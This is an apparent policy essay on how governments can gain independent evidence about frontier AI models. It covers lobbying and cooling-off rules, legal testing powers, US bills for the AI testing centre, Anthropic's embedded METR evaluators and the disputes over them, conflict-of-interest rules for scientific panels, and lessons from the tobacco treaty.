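These laws protect a government's decisions from its own former staff, but in treaty talks the decisions of other governments matter just as much. George Osborne, a former British chancellor, joined OpenAI to run its work with governments around the world. He left office in 2016, so even a very long cooling-off period would have ended. The British rules also would not have stopped him from lobbying abroad.

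American law has one rule about negotiations, which bars former officials, for a year after they leave, from using confidential information from a trade or treaty negotiation they worked on to advise anyone else about it. But the rule covers only certain trade agreements and treaties that need the Senate's consent. The declarations and company promises from the AI summits needed no such consent, so an American official could have helped draft the Seoul commitments and then advised a developer on the next set without breaking the rule.

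A country can partly protect itself from foreign lobbyists by making them register. Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but leaves out companies' own staff, so an American official who joined OpenAI and then lobbied British ministers as an employee would not have to register. Extending the register to in-house lobbyists would not deprive the government of any expertise.

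### Legal powers, money and published results

Even officials without conflicts of interest need evidence about the models. A legal power to demand that evidence would reduce governments' dependence on company-supplied evaluations and stop developers from withdrawing access when they dislike a finding. Governments would still need people able to use the evidence.

The EU's powers are still too new to judge. The American case shows how easily a government can lose such powers. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

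Britain still relies on AI companies agreeing to let it test their models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some in Britain feared only Washington would end up reviewing frontier AI. Two weeks later Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not propose a legal right to test models.

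Two American bills would strengthen the testing centre. One is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June. Some lawmakers wanted it to provide more than $20 million a year, but Transformer reports that a House rule limited them to that amount. The bill would also order a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, perhaps to Energy, War or State, because Commerce's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. Moving it to State would put the testers closer to the negotiators, but also to diplomats who might want convenient results.

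The draft of the other bill, the Great American AI Act, went further. It would authorise $100 million a year and have the centre license independent auditors. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also override state AI laws for that period. Transformer thinks this provision all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress, because most Democrats found it too broad. Overriding state laws could also have reduced what governments know, because California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

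A law would make the American testing centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a secure job, but it would not guarantee the centre's independence. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by law and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that it wouldn't need yearly appropriations. But in February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, ordered staff to stop most of their work. A requirement to publish results might protect the testing centre better than money alone, because people would notice if the reports stopped.

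Publication also helps other governments. If a developer tells ten countries that its model is safe, one public report from UK AISI lets all ten check the claim. The ozone treaty's technical panel shows that publication can work when experts from industry write the advice. But a report may help attackers, and a developer may withdraw voluntary access after an embarrassing report. Testers can reduce the risk of helping attackers by delaying the details, but only a legal right of access solves the problem of developers withdrawing it.

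National positions are even harder to see. In late November 2026 the MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office whether it had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, or about proposals to let the American government halt dangerous development. The minister, Chris Elmore, replied that Britain talks regularly to the United States about AI, and that G7 foreign ministers had discussed safety risks in November (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He did not say whether either subject had come up. Diplomats have good reasons to keep talks private, but they could publish the technical advice behind a position once the talks are over.

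### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier AI developer permanently host a team of outside evaluators with the same access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trains its models. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei made this one of five principles for a law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development.

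The best argument for embedded evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for a long time before release. The risk depends partly on the company's monitoring, which a visiting tester never sees. Apollo is an evaluator that hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the argument is sound.

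Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators this kind of access without waiting for a law. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, which had already reviewed some of the company's risk reports, was getting such access. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the September White House accord covers internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, but is voluntary.

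Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, and a dispute with British MPs shows how they work together in practice.

In October METR reported on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Byrne's committee asked for the parts of the report that Anthropic had removed. On 4 December White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence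 Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right, provided the committee can keep it confidential. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have little practical means of punishing a company that refuses. British legislators who wanted to check METR's important public claim about Anthropic therefore depended on the company's permission.

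Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but it does not weaken the ties. According to Financial News, METR grew out of a group that Christiano founded, and Christiano once shared a home with Amodei. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify people with ties this close.

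Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority but can still come to defer to the people they watch. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that its staff were too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who share an office with a developer every day would face the same risk of cultural capture. Rotating them between companies would help reduce that risk.

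Another difficulty is that companies can outspend governments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a second team, led by Faculty, now owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, about four and a half times UK AISI's regular budget and forty times what Congress gives the American centre. The programme will create new experts, but it will also compete with governments for the few who exist now.

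Anthropic says evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. It also admits that nobody has settled how to pay for their work, what they may see or how they should report. A law could address several of these problems by making developers pay a levy into a public fund. A government body could then choose the evaluators and give them a right of access that the company can't withdraw. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and this arrangement would at least take the choice of evaluator away from it. Other governments would still depend on what an American law allowed the evaluators to tell them.

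### Outside advisers, scientific panels and delegations

Governments can also take advice from people outside both government and the companies. JASON's scientists could judge the weapons laboratories' claims because they had clearance to see secret data. Most academics who advise on AI lack similar access to unreleased models, and some depend on companies for research money. Outside advisers are therefore most useful when the government has a legal power to access such models and can share that access with them.

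International panels have different rules on conflicts of interest. The UN's scientific panel on AI requires its members to disclose their interests, and the resolution that created it allows no more than two members from the same country or organisation. The EU's AI Act is stricter, requiring experts on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of every AI provider. This excludes company employees, including the people who know most about current models.

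Since 2011, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has asked its authors to declare their interests, and it normally excludes anyone with a conflict that it can't resolve. It can make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique if it discloses the conflict, which is a useful compromise. The rules also distinguish a conflict of interest from a strong opinion, so an author who firmly believes something but stands to gain nothing from it has no conflict. The same distinction would help with AI experts, many of whom hold strong views on safety that have nothing to do with their employer. There is little evidence on whether any of these rules has changed a panel's conclusions.

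Delegations to negotiations usually face fewer rules than panels. In 2023 the UN climate talks began requiring attendees to state their affiliation. That year a coalition of campaign groups counted 2,456 fossil fuel lobbyists, compared with 636 the year before. Attendance had grown a lot, but the campaigners attributed part of the rise to the new rule, which made lobbyists easier to find. Disclosure did not keep the industry away, and the campaigners still counted more than 1,700 lobbyists the following year.

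Publishing a list of delegates to AI talks, with their current and recent employers, would be cheap and wouldn't deprive governments of expertise. The list would reveal delegates who work for companies, as some countries' delegates to shipping talks do. It would miss most of the influence that matters, because a company that briefs officials months earlier doesn't need a delegate at the talks. Governments could also name the companies whose technical advice they used.

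### What the tobacco treaty offers

The strictest rule on industry influence is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the industry. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet companies only when strictly necessary, and as openly as possible. Governments should also refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, and should not put its employees on delegations to the treaty's meetings.

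Unlike the cooling-off rules, this one covers international negotiations. It also applies to a government's relationship with a whole industry, not just to individuals. Under a similar rule for AI, Britain could not have made its voluntary testing agreements, invited developers to Bletchley as partners, or accepted model credits for its biosecurity laboratory.

Article 5.3 of the tobacco control convention has a mixed record. Nearly every country has joined the convention, and the article gives campaigners a standard to cite when an official gets too close to a tobacco company. But many governments apply it poorly. In the 2023 edition of the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which civil society groups compile, more countries had worsened than improved since the previous edition. Smoking has fallen in much of the world, but taxes, advertising bans and public health campaigns also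 contributed, so the fall doesn't show that Article 5.3 worked.

The guidelines start from the idea that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with public health. That is easy to defend for a product that kills many of its regular users, but much harder for AI, which also helps doctors and scientists. Governments can also learn about smoking from epidemiologists who have never worked for a tobacco company, whereas much of what they need to know about frontier models is known only to the developers. A full ban on cooperation with AI companies would therefore make officials more independent but leave them much worse informed.

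One part of the tobacco approach would transfer well. In 2016, when tobacco companies challenged Britain's rules on plain packaging, the High Court judge Nicholas Green gave limited weight to much of their expert evidence. He did so partly because the experts had generally not submitted their work to peer review or checked it against the companies' internal documents. Negotiators could likewise listen to any AI developer, but give less weight to a test result if the developer won't let an independent expert see the records behind it or repeat the test. A developer that wanted to influence the government's position would then have a reason to open its records.
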